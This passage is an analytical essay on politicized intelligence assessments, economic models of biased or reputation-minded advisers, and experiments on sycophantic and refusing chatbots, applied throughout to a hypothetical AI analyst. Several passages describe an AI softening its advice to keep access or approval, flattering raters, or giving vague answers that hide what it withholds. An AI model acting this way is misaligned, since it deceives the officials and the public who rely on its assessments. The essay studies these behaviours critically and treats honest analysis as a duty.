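He also had as much access as any intelligence chief could want. But he did not use his position to bring the analysts' doubts into the public debate, so they had little influence on it.

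A later case is harder to classify. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, told Congress that the intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June President Trump publicly said she was wrong. She then said her testimony had been taken "out of context" and that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" (Wiggins, 2025). Her full statement added that this depended on Iran deciding to finish assembling one. The two positions are compatible, since a country can be able to build a weapon without building one, but her emphasis had moved towards the president's view. Gabbard kept her post for another year before resigning for family reasons. Softening may sometimes protect a job, at least for a while, and Rovner's two examples don't rule that out.

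### Why leaders ask for slanted assessments

Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argues that leaders risk scandal to change intelligence assessments because they want help persuading other people. A president can ignore an assessment, but a leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs support at home. Intelligence agencies' agreement is unusually persuasive because the public assumes that the agencies know things nobody else does.

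Rovner tested this idea on three pairs of cases. He asked why the Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it, why Nixon and Gerald Ford, despite their differences, both politicized intelligence on Soviet weapons, and how the American and British governments responded to intelligence before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than how the agencies were organised or the personalities of those involved.

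If he is right, both Kent and Kendall overrated the importance of analysts' distance from policymakers. A leader who needs public backing will pressure distant analysts as well as close ones, while a leader who needs only private advice has little reason to pressure either. Davis argued that policymakers want accurate premises because they want to succeed. The theory also explains why that motive gives analysts so little protection after a decision. By then the leader wants the assessment for its effect on voters or legislators. An AI analyst would face the same pressure if its assessments carried weight with the public, and much less if only its user saw them.

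### Two agencies that held firm

The State Department's intelligence bureau is the best-known dissenter on Iraq. In the classified estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. Like experts at the Energy Department, it doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. It also thought reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa were highly dubious. It did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons.

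The dissent did not stop the war. The caveat reached every reader of the full document, but the CIA's public version did not identify the bureau or give its alternative view of the nuclear programme. Even so, the bureau kept its access to its own secretary of state, Colin Powell. Its analysts reviewed a draft of his February 2003 presentation to the United Nations on the case against Iraq. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on Iraq, they marked 38 claims in one version as weak or unsupported, and Powell's team removed or changed 28 of them. Powell still used the claim about the tubes in his speech.

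The bureau's record fits poorly with Kent's view of organisation. It belonged to a policy department, where he expected loyalty to wear down analysts' judgment, yet it did better on the nuclear question than the more independent CIA. But Powell, the analysts' boss, was less eager for war than the White House and so had less reason to press them. The bureau's reputation rose after the invasion, when its nuclear dissent turned out to be right. Thomas Fingar, who had helped run the bureau in 2002, took charge of analysis for the intelligence community in 2005.

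Under Fingar, the agencies produced an estimate in November 2007 that was just as unwelcome. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, although it was still enriching uranium and could restart the programme. In 2005 they had described Iran as determined to build nuclear weapons, and weeks before the 2007 estimate Bush had linked a nuclear-armed Iran to the danger of a third world war. There is no public evidence that the White House asked for a different answer, so the case is better evidence of what happens after an unwelcome finding than after a refusal to change one.

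The administration published the estimate's main judgments in December 2007. Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action, and he wondered whether the analysts had overcorrected for their mistake on Iraq. Rovner writes that nothing suggests Bush disputed the agencies' judgments on Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the memoir. Still, Fingar stayed in his post until the end of 2008, and the agencies kept their basic judgment under President Obama. Rovner considered relations between analysts and policymakers on Iran healthy during the nuclear negotiations of 2015.

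Officials who held firm did not always lose access, and in 2007 they had more influence on a major decision than Helms or Tenet gained by softening. But much of that influence came from publication. The estimate constrained Bush because other people could read it, whether or not it persuaded him. A policymaker constrained this way has a reason to keep the next assessment unpublished.

### Whether distance caused the mistake over Cuba

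Distance from policymakers is a poor explanation for the mistaken estimate of September 1962. Brown blames distance because he thinks closer analysts would have seen how the American missiles in Turkey looked to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. But analysts did not need a seat in policy meetings to know about those missiles, because the American and Turkish governments had announced the plan in 1959. People at the centre of policymaking also missed the connection. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the crisis, Kennedy told his advisers that the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to remind him that it had. The four leading experts on the Soviet Union whom Kent questioned had believed the estimate too.

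John McCone, the CIA's director, was an exception. In August 1962 he told Kennedy that he suspected Moscow would send offensive missiles to Cuba. He reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles the Soviet Union was already installing there must be meant to protect something valuable. McCone attended policy meetings, but any analyst with the same photographs of those anti-aircraft missiles could have made his argument.

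Brown's case would be stronger if it concerned the secret American campaign to overthrow Fidel Castro. Only a small circle knew its full extent, and analysts who did not know about it could have underestimated how much Moscow feared an invasion of Cuba. That would be a real drawback of distance from policymakers, because the analysts would have lacked a fact about American policy that newspapers did not carry. Brown does not raise this possibility, and establishing it would require knowing what the analysts who wrote the estimate had been told.

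Kent argued that his office had made the right call on the information available and could not be responsible for Khrushchev's "incredible wrongness". Khrushchev did misjudge how Kennedy would react, but an estimate of what a foreign leader will do has to allow for the leader's mistakes. Kent kept his position as head of the office until 1967, despite a serious error that most of the government had shared.

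### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

The clearest recent case of officials who held firm and then lost their jobs began in late January 2025, when Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, made an ordinary request for an assessment of the links between Venezuela's government and Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The request went to the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which combines the views of the American intelligence agencies and works under the DNI. In February the council judged that the government was probably not directing the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport suspected members without the usual procedures. His legal case relied on the claim that Venezuela's government directed the gang. Five days later *The New York Times* reported that the agencies disagreed.

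*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS, lays out in order the leaked emails that show what happened next. On 24 March Joe Kent, then Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". According to Savage, Barnes and Haberman in the *Times*, he told a group of intelligence officials on 3 April that the text needed some rewriting and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

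Harding also gives an innocent explanation. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had interviewed detained migrants, and Joe Kent may have wanted the council to consider those interviews. Davis's rules would allow such a request. But that explanation fits the first email better than the second, which gives a political reason for the changes. Gabbard's office called the *Times* report "false and fabricated", and Harding cautions that leaked extracts give an incomplete picture.

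Accounts of Collins's response differ. Curlee and Feinberg write that he refused to rethink the assessment. The Spokesman-Review carried a report in which people briefed on the events said he agreed to produce an updated assessment while trying to protect the council's integrity. The second account fits better with the document itself, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April. In a passage that the Miami Herald quotes, the council judged that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. It reasoned that Venezuelan police treated the gang as a threat, that the government both cooperated and clashed with armed groups, and that such a loosely organised gang would be hard to command.

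The new version also recorded a partial dissent from FBI analysts, who agreed with the overall judgment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate and used them to destabilise other countries. Most of the other agencies considered the intelligence behind that view not credible, partly because detained migrants had a motive to incriminate the Venezuelan government. Collins's council had redone the work, shown the disagreement and kept its conclusion, which is close to what Davis advised analysts to do under pressure.

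Gabbard's office released the memo on 5 May in response to a freedom-of-information request. On 13 May she removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Her office said they opposed Trump, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that officials also told reporters about whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined the president's agenda. Harding, noting their decades of service, finds the accusation that they politicized intelligence "extremely difficult to believe".

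The *Washington Post*, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that it was unclear what direct part either official had played in drafting the memo, which leaves some doubt about whether they lost their jobs because of what they wrote. They kept their posts for five weeks after the council finished the memo and lost them eight days after it became public. This timing fits Rovner's theory that leaders care most about assessments when they affect a public argument, although Gabbard may have had other reasons for the removals or needed time to arrange them.

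Joe Kent had pressed for the rewrite, but the Senate still confirmed him to a senior counterterrorism post in a party-line vote on 30 July, over the objections of Senator Mark Warner's office (2025).

The council fared worse. Gabbard moved it directly into her own office, which said this would block politicization. She also began requiring that she or a deputy approve every report. One intelligence official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that the extra steps had cut the flow of reports "to a trickle". An official from Gabbard's office replied that such reviews were normal and would make the council's work less political. The CIA also stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) links this to tension between the CIA and Gabbard's office, so the Venezuela dispute was not necessarily the cause.

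After Gabbard resigned in June 2026, her acting successor, Bill Pulte, dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff, according to Curlee and Feinberg. By November the CIA had started to co-write some assessments again. Kent's warning about organisation looks stronger here than it did in 2002, because although the council's conclusion stood despite the pressure, the DNI could still replace its leaders and decide which of its reports to distribute.

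### Firings, revoked clearances and the CIA survey

The Venezuela dispute was one of several moves against intelligence staff in 2025 and 2026. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. One of them, who had served for 41 years, says in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* that he learned of it from a friend who had seen the list. Nobody had warned him or told him what he was supposed to have done. He believes the purpose was to frighten those still serving into silence.

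Many of the 37 had worked on the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). They lost their clearances nearly nine years after that election. So softening an assessment to please one president does not protect an official from the next, who may object to it for the opposite reason.

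In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also retracted or ordered revisions to 19 past intelligence products. He released three of them, from 2015, 2020 and 2021, on gay and transgender activists in the Middle East, shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic, and women in white extremist movements. The CIA said they fell short of its standards of impartiality. It could be right about any of them, since analysts can also slant their work towards their own politics. But analysts writing today know that a later director may judge their papers by different standards.

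Curlee, who argues that these measures teach analysts to stay silent, has a personal stake. The CIA fired her in 2025 after nearly 20 years in intelligence, and she told Nawaz and Vela, in *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence*, that she had been targeted for being a transgender woman. Her dismissal and those of more than a hundred other transgender intelligence officers did not follow disputes over assessments, so counting them as punishment for honest analysis would exaggerate the evidence.

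The main evidence of the effect on people who kept their jobs is the CIA ombudsman's survey, which *The Atlantic* reported in July 2026. According to Raw Story, respondents were particularly troubled by the revoked clearances. They also cited a president who misrepresented intelligence in public and told his advisers to look for evidence that someone had stolen the 2020 election. A passage quoted by Outside the Beltway shows that some felt pressure to reach preferred conclusions. Neither account gives a percentage, and worried employees may be more likely to answer a voluntary survey. The rise in concern since Trump's return is still some evidence, because earlier surveys should have had the same bias.

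The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* quotes Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, as saying there is "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics. Himes belongs to the opposition, and it is hard to count the papers that analysts never write.

The dismissals also make it riskier to report a problem. An essay in Lawfare argues that public firings and weaker job protections have closed off inspectors general and other internal channels to officials who want to raise concerns. A complaint protects an assessment only if the person who receives it can act against the person who caused the problem, but according to Curlee and Feinberg, the ombudsman for analysis answers to the same leaders who might apply the pressure.

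An AI analyst would not lose a career over an unwelcome answer or be frightened by seeing a colleague lose one. But the officials who configure it and the company that supplies it do have something to lose, and they can change how it answers next time.

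## Models of advice in which honesty can cost access

No one can tell from history whether Helms made a good trade when he gave way on one Soviet missile, but economists have used mathematical models to study similar choices. They specify what an adviser and a decision maker know and want, then work out how the two would behave if both reasoned well. The models can show which conditions make it attractive for analysts to soften their findings, but not how often real analysts do so. Some of those conditions differ for an AI.

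### An adviser with different aims

Much of this work starts from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision maker, who then acts. Economists call the message cheap talk because the adviser gives up nothing by sending it and the decision maker cannot verify it.

In a simple version, the truth is a number ω between 0 and 1, such as the probability that sanctions will bring down a foreign government within a year. The policymaker wants to act on ω. The analyst favours sanctions and wants the policymaker to act as if the probability were ω + b, where b is the size of the analyst's bias. Both know b.

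If the bias b is above zero, complete honesty cannot last. With a bias of 0.12, an analyst who thinks the probability is 0.40 will say 0.52 to a policymaker who believes every number. A policymaker who expects this will subtract 0.12, so the analyst will say 0.64, and exact numbers will soon mean nothing. Vaguer statements can remain credible. At this bias, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the policymaker acts on the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.13 or 0.63. An analyst who believes exactly 0.26 would like the policymaker to act on 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so analysts on either side of the line have no reason to misreport which side they are on.

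Each range is 4b longer than the one below it, and the maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 therefore allow up to seven, four, three and two ranges. At a bias of 0.25 or more there is only one range, and the advice conveys nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but their corrected proof shows that the theorem is still true.

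Because the lower ranges are shorter, this analyst can say fairly precisely that sanctions will fail but only vaguely that they will work. Advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning tells the policymaker more. Nixon believed that CIA analysts leaned against his policies. Whether or not he was right, that belief gave him a reason to discount their reassuring judgments about Moscow.

The model partly supports Kendall, since an adviser can credibly say more when the adviser and the policymaker want similar things. But it doesn't address Kent's fear that analysts who shared a policymaker's purposes would misread the evidence, because the adviser in the model always sees the truth and bias affects only what the adviser reports.

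In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modeled a decision maker who has some independent evidence and showed that this evidence can make the adviser's message less informative. The officials Medina described, who read the raw reports themselves, may have had this effect on analysts whose aims differed from theirs.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a series of experiments with people in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts, while receivers trusted biased messages too much or discounted information too heavily.

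AI models also reveal more than the theory allows. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models in the adviser's position and collected almost 40,000 messages. They left one model out of the combined results because it often failed to follow the required format. The others mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. At that bias, the models averaged about 0.82 on a scale from 0 (messages convey nothing) to 1 (messages convey everything), compared with 0.18 for the theory's most informative arrangement.

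Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt included the number of ranges the theory allows, the reasoning models stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. They were able to be strategically vague, but mostly were not without a hint in the prompt. The receiver in the test also knew exactly how much to subtract from the sender's estimate, whereas a minister cannot know this about an AI analyst's estimate.

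### An adviser judged by the boss's opinion

An adviser with no view about policy may still distort a report to earn a good rating. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this can happen when a firm rewards workers based on their supervisors' subjective judgment.

Suppose a boss needs to know some quantity X. A worker can study the question and form an estimate S, which improves with effort. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn X, the boss can judge the worker's effort only by how close S comes to B. A careful worker will usually come closer than a lazy one, because S and B are both estimates of X. But a worker who finds out B can also come closer by adjusting the estimate toward it.

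Suppose the evidence supports a 30 percent chance that a rebel movement will collapse, and the analyst hears that the minister thinks the chance is 70 percent. An analyst who wants a good rating might write 50. If the minister takes this as an independent estimate, he will count his own opinion twice, once directly and once through the analyst. This can happen even if nobody presses the analyst to change a conclusion and the minister wants the truth.

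Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. He also expects decisions to become more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports, so the problem may lie in the contracts Prendergast considered. A ministry that uses an AI analyst would still have to find and apply such a contract, and an official does not do this by simply keeping the system whose answers seem sensible.

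The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. If the model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until the worker had reported, but bosses who have yes-men usually announce theirs. Hanson suggests that they want to display dominance, or that their own bosses will think badly of a manager whose staff disagree with him. The second explanation resembles Rovner's, in which leaders want agreement because other people are watching.

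Kent's secretive commanders did roughly what the model recommends, though they were worried about hope and fear rather than ratings. A minister who makes speeches cannot be as secretive, but can reward accuracy instead of agreement whenever the truth eventually comes out. That is hard to do with Kendall's contingent predictions. If an analyst says that the government will fall by June, everyone can check in July, but if the analyst says that grain shipments would save it and the policymaker sends no grain, nobody learns whether the analyst was right. Policymakers can therefore often judge the forecasts that Kendall thought most useful only by whether they sound right.

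Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which puts a rater in the position of the boss in Prendergast's model. Ratings can reward accuracy if raters are able to check an answer. When they can't, an AI that guesses their opinion and agrees may score better than one that follows the evidence, which is one way sycophancy can arise.

### An adviser who means well

*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. She cares about her reputation only because she hopes he will listen to her next time. One example is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she said what she thought, officials might decide that she was soft and discount her other advice.

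The model has two rounds. In a first round about Cuba, engagement and pressure are equally likely beforehand to be the right policy. The adviser has evidence that is usually right but sometimes misleading. Officials don't know whether she is unbiased or belongs to a group that always wants engagement. They hear her advice, choose how far to engage, and later learn which policy was right. They then revise their opinion of her and, in the second round, consult her about something new.

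Suppose the evidence is right three times in four, officials start with even odds that an adviser is sound, and sound advisers tell the truth while biased ones always recommend engagement. If she recommends pressure, she must be sound, so her reputation rises from 50 to 100 percent. If she recommends engagement and events prove her right, it still falls to 43 percent, because biased advisers recommend engagement more often than sound ones do. If events prove her wrong, it falls to 20 percent. Before the outcome is known, her recommendation of engagement raises officials' confidence in that policy only from 50 to 58 percent, while a fully trusted adviser's would have raised it to 75.

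A sound adviser whose evidence favours engagement therefore has a reason to recommend pressure. Morris proves that the first round of advice conveys no information if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one. As sound advisers recommend pressure more often regardless of the evidence, officials can no longer learn anything from the recommendation, including whether an adviser is sound. The advisers therefore give up honest advice without protecting their reputation.

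This describes Helms's position better than simple obedience does. Nixon thought liberals ran the agency, and he would have expected liberals to judge that the SS-9 was not a first-strike weapon. The same problem could arise with an AI. If officials suspect that a company's model leans left, it will lose credibility whenever its honest answers suit the left, even when those answers turn out to be correct. The company would then have a reason to train the model away from such answers in general, which would slant it to the right.

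In Morris's model, complete silence is certain only when the present question is relatively unimportant. Officials also gain from tracking reputations, because biased advisers sometimes behave better to look sound, and officials learn whom to trust. These gains can outweigh the loss of honest advice. The silence result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If bad advisers just wanted the decision maker to be wrong, telling the truth would carry no penalty.

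Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, extend the model and find that in some circumstances unbiased experts take the unpopular side to protect their reputations. An analyst who refuses a request may be defending the evidence or trying to look independent.

Shared aims do not guarantee honest advice, even when reputation plays no part. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser and a decision maker agree about which projects are better, but the adviser ignores what the decision maker would gain by rejecting them all. The adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better on paper, because it is more likely to be approved, even when another project would be better for both of them. An analyst who badly wants influence could do the same with policy options.

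### One access decision in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between honesty and access. An analyst thinks a policymaker is about to make a mistake. Avoiding it is worth 20, and all later consultations with this policymaker are worth 90. A blunt answer has a 0.2 chance of changing the decision and a 0.1 chance of ending the relationship, so its expected value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.1 × 90 = −5. A softened answer has a value of 0 because it keeps access but does not prevent the mistake, so softening looks better.

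Suppose the policymaker has a 0.3 chance of discovering the softening, and that discovery would halve the value of later consultations. The expected loss from softening is then 0.3 × 45, or 13.5. Softening becomes worse than bluntness once the chance of discovery passes about 0.11, since 0.11 × 45 is about 5.

The analyst could also give an honest answer with careful caveats, which might, for example, have a 0.15 chance of changing the decision and only a 0.02 chance of ending access.

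| Answer | Expected gain on this decision | Expected loss of later value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and honest | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Softened, with no chance of discovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softened, with a 0.3 chance of discovery | 0 | 13.5 | −13.5 |
| Honest, with careful caveats | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The caveated answer comes out best, but only narrowly. If its chance of ending access were above about 0.03 instead of 0.02, softening with no risk of discovery would again be better. An analyst is unlikely to be able to predict a minister's reaction precisely enough to tell those two probabilities apart.

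Later consultations are worth 90 only if the analyst will be honest in them, but an analyst who softens today to protect future influence will face the same calculation next time. If she would always soften when a question is contested, only the uncontested questions should count. If those are worth less than 40, being blunt today is better than softening, even with no risk of discovery.

### What changes for an AI

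An AI has no career to protect, but it could still have a reason to shade its advice. Morris's adviser shades hers because she wants to be useful later, not because of her salary, and an AI system trained to be useful over the long run could reach the same conclusion. A system that treated each question separately, with no regard for whether anyone would consult it again, would not have this motive.

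Even then, its users and developers could produce the same result. A ministry that keeps the systems whose answers it likes and replaces the others will end up with an agreeable one, even if no system tried to avoid replacement. The supplier may retrain a model to keep the contract, or the ministry may change the model's instructions. In those cases the AI keeps its access but is no longer honest, an outcome the calculation above leaves out. This may also attract less attention than Collins's removal did, since nobody has to leave a job.

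Copies of one system also share a reputation. Suppose ten offices use the same AI analyst, each asks one contested question, and each softened answer has a 0.02 chance of discovery. For a single human analyst that risk would be tolerable, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 45, or 0.9. But the chance that at least one of the ten offices discovers the softening is about 0.18. If a single discovery halves trust in the analyst at all ten, the expected loss from softening is about 8.2 per office, more than the 5 lost through bluntness. The break-even chance of discovery per answer falls from about 11 percent to just over 1 percent.

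That argument for honesty assumes that news of softened answers spreads among offices but anger at blunt ones does not. If one offended minister could cancel the system for everyone, and each office had a 0.1 chance of being offended enough to do so, the chance of cancellation would be about 0.65. Each office would then lose about 55 from bluntness, and even the caveated answer would come out at −13.5. There is some reason to expect the two reactions to spread differently, since a slanted answer should worry everyone who relies on the system, while a blunt one mainly annoys the official who wanted a different answer. But much depends on who can cancel the contract, and officials may find it easier to switch suppliers than to replace a trusted colleague.

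Officials can also repeat a question to an AI in a way they can't with a person, which eases Pillar's difficulty in proving that a preference influenced an assessment. An inspector can give the same version of the system the same evidence several times, with the minister's preference included, removed and reversed. If the estimate of collapse averages 30 percent without the preference and 50 percent with it, the inspector has found the slant. Morris shows that concern for reputation can support truth-telling instead of undermining it if an adviser can prove afterwards what her evidence was. Repeated runs partly meet that condition for an AI analyst.

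Repeated runs still do not prove that an answer is true, because a system could make the same error every time. The inspector also needs the original documents, the instructions and access to the same version of the model. An adviser under scrutiny can also mislead by leaving things out. *Verification Required* (2026) reports this in a test pairing an AI sender with an AI receiver. Disclosure rules largely stopped the sender from inventing facts, but it began revealing only the favourable ones. Checks on an AI analyst would therefore have to examine what it omits as well as what it claims.

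The calculation does not yet include the effect of escalation on what officials tell the system. An official who thinks the system might report a conversation may tell it less, even when planning nothing improper. If such caution reduced the value of later consultations by a tenth, the ministry would lose 9, as much as the expected loss of access from one blunt answer, even if the system never reported anyone. The possibility of being reported would also deter some officials from asking for a slanted paper. A narrow, published rule about what the system reports, and to whom, should reduce the caution more than the deterrence, though none of these models tests that.

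### What the models leave out

All three models assume that the decision maker wants to know the truth. When leaders instead want an assessment for its effect on other people, as Rovner describes, the harm falls on legislators or voters who never asked for the analyst's advice. The 20 and the 90 in the calculation include only effects through one policymaker, so they omit the effects on a senator who votes after reading the public version, or on a later official who finds an accurate dissent in the files.

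The models also treat honesty mostly as a means to influence. An analyst may owe readers an accurate account even when it will change nothing and lose the analyst future meetings. The American standards make no exception for softening a judgment to preserve access. Someone who accepts that duty can use the calculation to choose between a blunt answer and a caveated one, but not to justify softening.

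Such a duty can also make advice more believable. Morris finds that an adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake, whether or not she is believed, is more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one. Officials have less reason to suspect her of managing her reputation, because she would give the same answer if she had no reputation to protect. Developers could try to train an AI analyst to be honest in this way, but officials would still need a way to check that the training had worked.

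## Experiments on how people treat advisers who disagree, hedge or refuse

The access calculation used invented numbers. Experiments could in principle replace some of them by measuring how often a blunt answer changes someone's mind and how often it drives them away. Researchers have run such experiments mostly on members of the public recruited online, who use a chatbot for a few minutes.

These experiments measure three outcomes that arguments about closeness tend to merge: whether people like an adviser, whether they consult it again, and whether its advice changes their beliefs or decisions. Researchers measure liking by asking people how satisfied they are with the adviser or how much they trust it. An analyst needs to be consulted again to have access, and needs to change beliefs or decisions to have influence. Being liked matters only if it leads to these other outcomes.

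### Disagreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most lifelike one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who heard approval rated both the quality of the answers and the AI's trustworthiness almost half a point higher than the others did. They were also 0.61 points (13 percent) more inclined to return with similar questions, about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

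In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They each read one reply and then wrote to the other party. Of those who read a critical reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who read an approving one. Their letters had no real consequences, but writing one is closer to making a decision than choosing a rating on a scale is.

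The critical AI therefore lost some goodwill but may still have influenced people. How much is unclear, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral adviser for comparison, having found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The whole gap could come from flattery making people surer of themselves. The stakes were also low. In the preprint, which covered two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose ambiguous conflicts so that participants' beliefs could change, and fairly minor ones to spare them distress.

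An average difference of 0.61 points also does not show how likely a relationship is to end, which is the probability used in the access calculation. Everyone might have become slightly cooler towards the critical AI, or a few people might have decided never to use it again.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) came closer to measuring how people choose an adviser. After short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, 500 people picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most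 objective advice. Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two AIs over the flattering one, and an official who has not yet made a decision might do the same.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied disagreements closer to foreign policy than personal quarrels are. They had 200 people debate three public questions with an AI: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. One group talked to a model in its default state, another to the same model instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two more to versions instructed to be agreeable. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

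Yet they did not end discussions sooner. They averaged 3.6 exchanges per discussion with the accuracy-first version and 3.4 with the default, a difference that could easily be chance. They changed their stated opinion in 36 percent of accuracy-first discussions and 38 percent of default ones. Their confidence fell in 14 percent of accuracy-first discussions and 4 percent of default ones, although the evidence for a difference among the four versions was borderline. The topics were matters of opinion, so nobody could say whether a change of mind was an improvement, though an analyst might count a loss of confidence as a success if someone had been too sure of a weak case. In a companion experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts.

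The agreeable versions got no better ratings than the default. The default model already agreed with users much of the time, so extra flattery may have made little difference. If so, officials who are used to an ordinary model may find a franker one cold. Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the model's manner, because their instructions changed both. If the manner was the problem, a more tactful version might recover the trust without changing any conclusion, a kind of packaging that Betts would allow.

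Other findings are mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated agreeable answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, while their attitudes became more extreme. But Naveed and Fain also cite research in which agreement did not always increase trust, depending on the task and how the AI expressed it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user who could not trust ChatGPT's evaluations because of its flattery. But only 1.29 percent of the online discussions in that study raised a problem of trust, and people who post complaints are not a representative sample of users.

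### Refusal

Early experiments compared different ways of refusing a request. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people often considered a brief refusal more frustrating and less useful than one that gave some information or pointed them elsewhere.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared several kinds of refusal with a full answer. They gave 480 people scripted requests, each with a harmless or harmful motive to act out, and showed them prepared replies. The table shows how many points lower each kind of refusal scored than a full answer on seven-point scales.

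| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to keep using the AI | Apparent transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 |

These effects are large. Willingness to keep using the AI was about 5.5 after a full answer and about 2.5 after a bare refusal. Giving a reason for the refusal recovered roughly a quarter of that drop.

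The partial answer did best, but Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague reply that seems cooperative and never admits to holding anything back. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. With a partial answer, an official who asked an AI analyst to predict a rebel movement's collapse would get a paragraph about the pressures on the movement that never said whether it would collapse. The official might be fairly content, but no reader would learn that the evidence was too weak to support a prediction. This is close to the soft politicization that Rovner describes. Zheng and colleagues did not test a direct answer with a proper caveat, so the popularity of partial answers is not evidence that officials would accept caveats.

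Some of the motives resembled a request to slant an assessment. In one, the participant was drafting a speech for a political group that wanted to misrepresent the effects of inflation. Most had nothing to do with assessments, and the published results do not separate that one from the rest. Participants acting out a harmful motive generally penalised refusals more heavily. A partial answer lowered their willingness to keep using the AI by about 1.75 points, compared with 0.7 when the motive was harmless. An official who knows that a request is improper might likewise resent a refusal more than an official who has asked for bolder wording in good faith. But the participants were pretending, and Zheng and colleagues could not check that they stayed in role.

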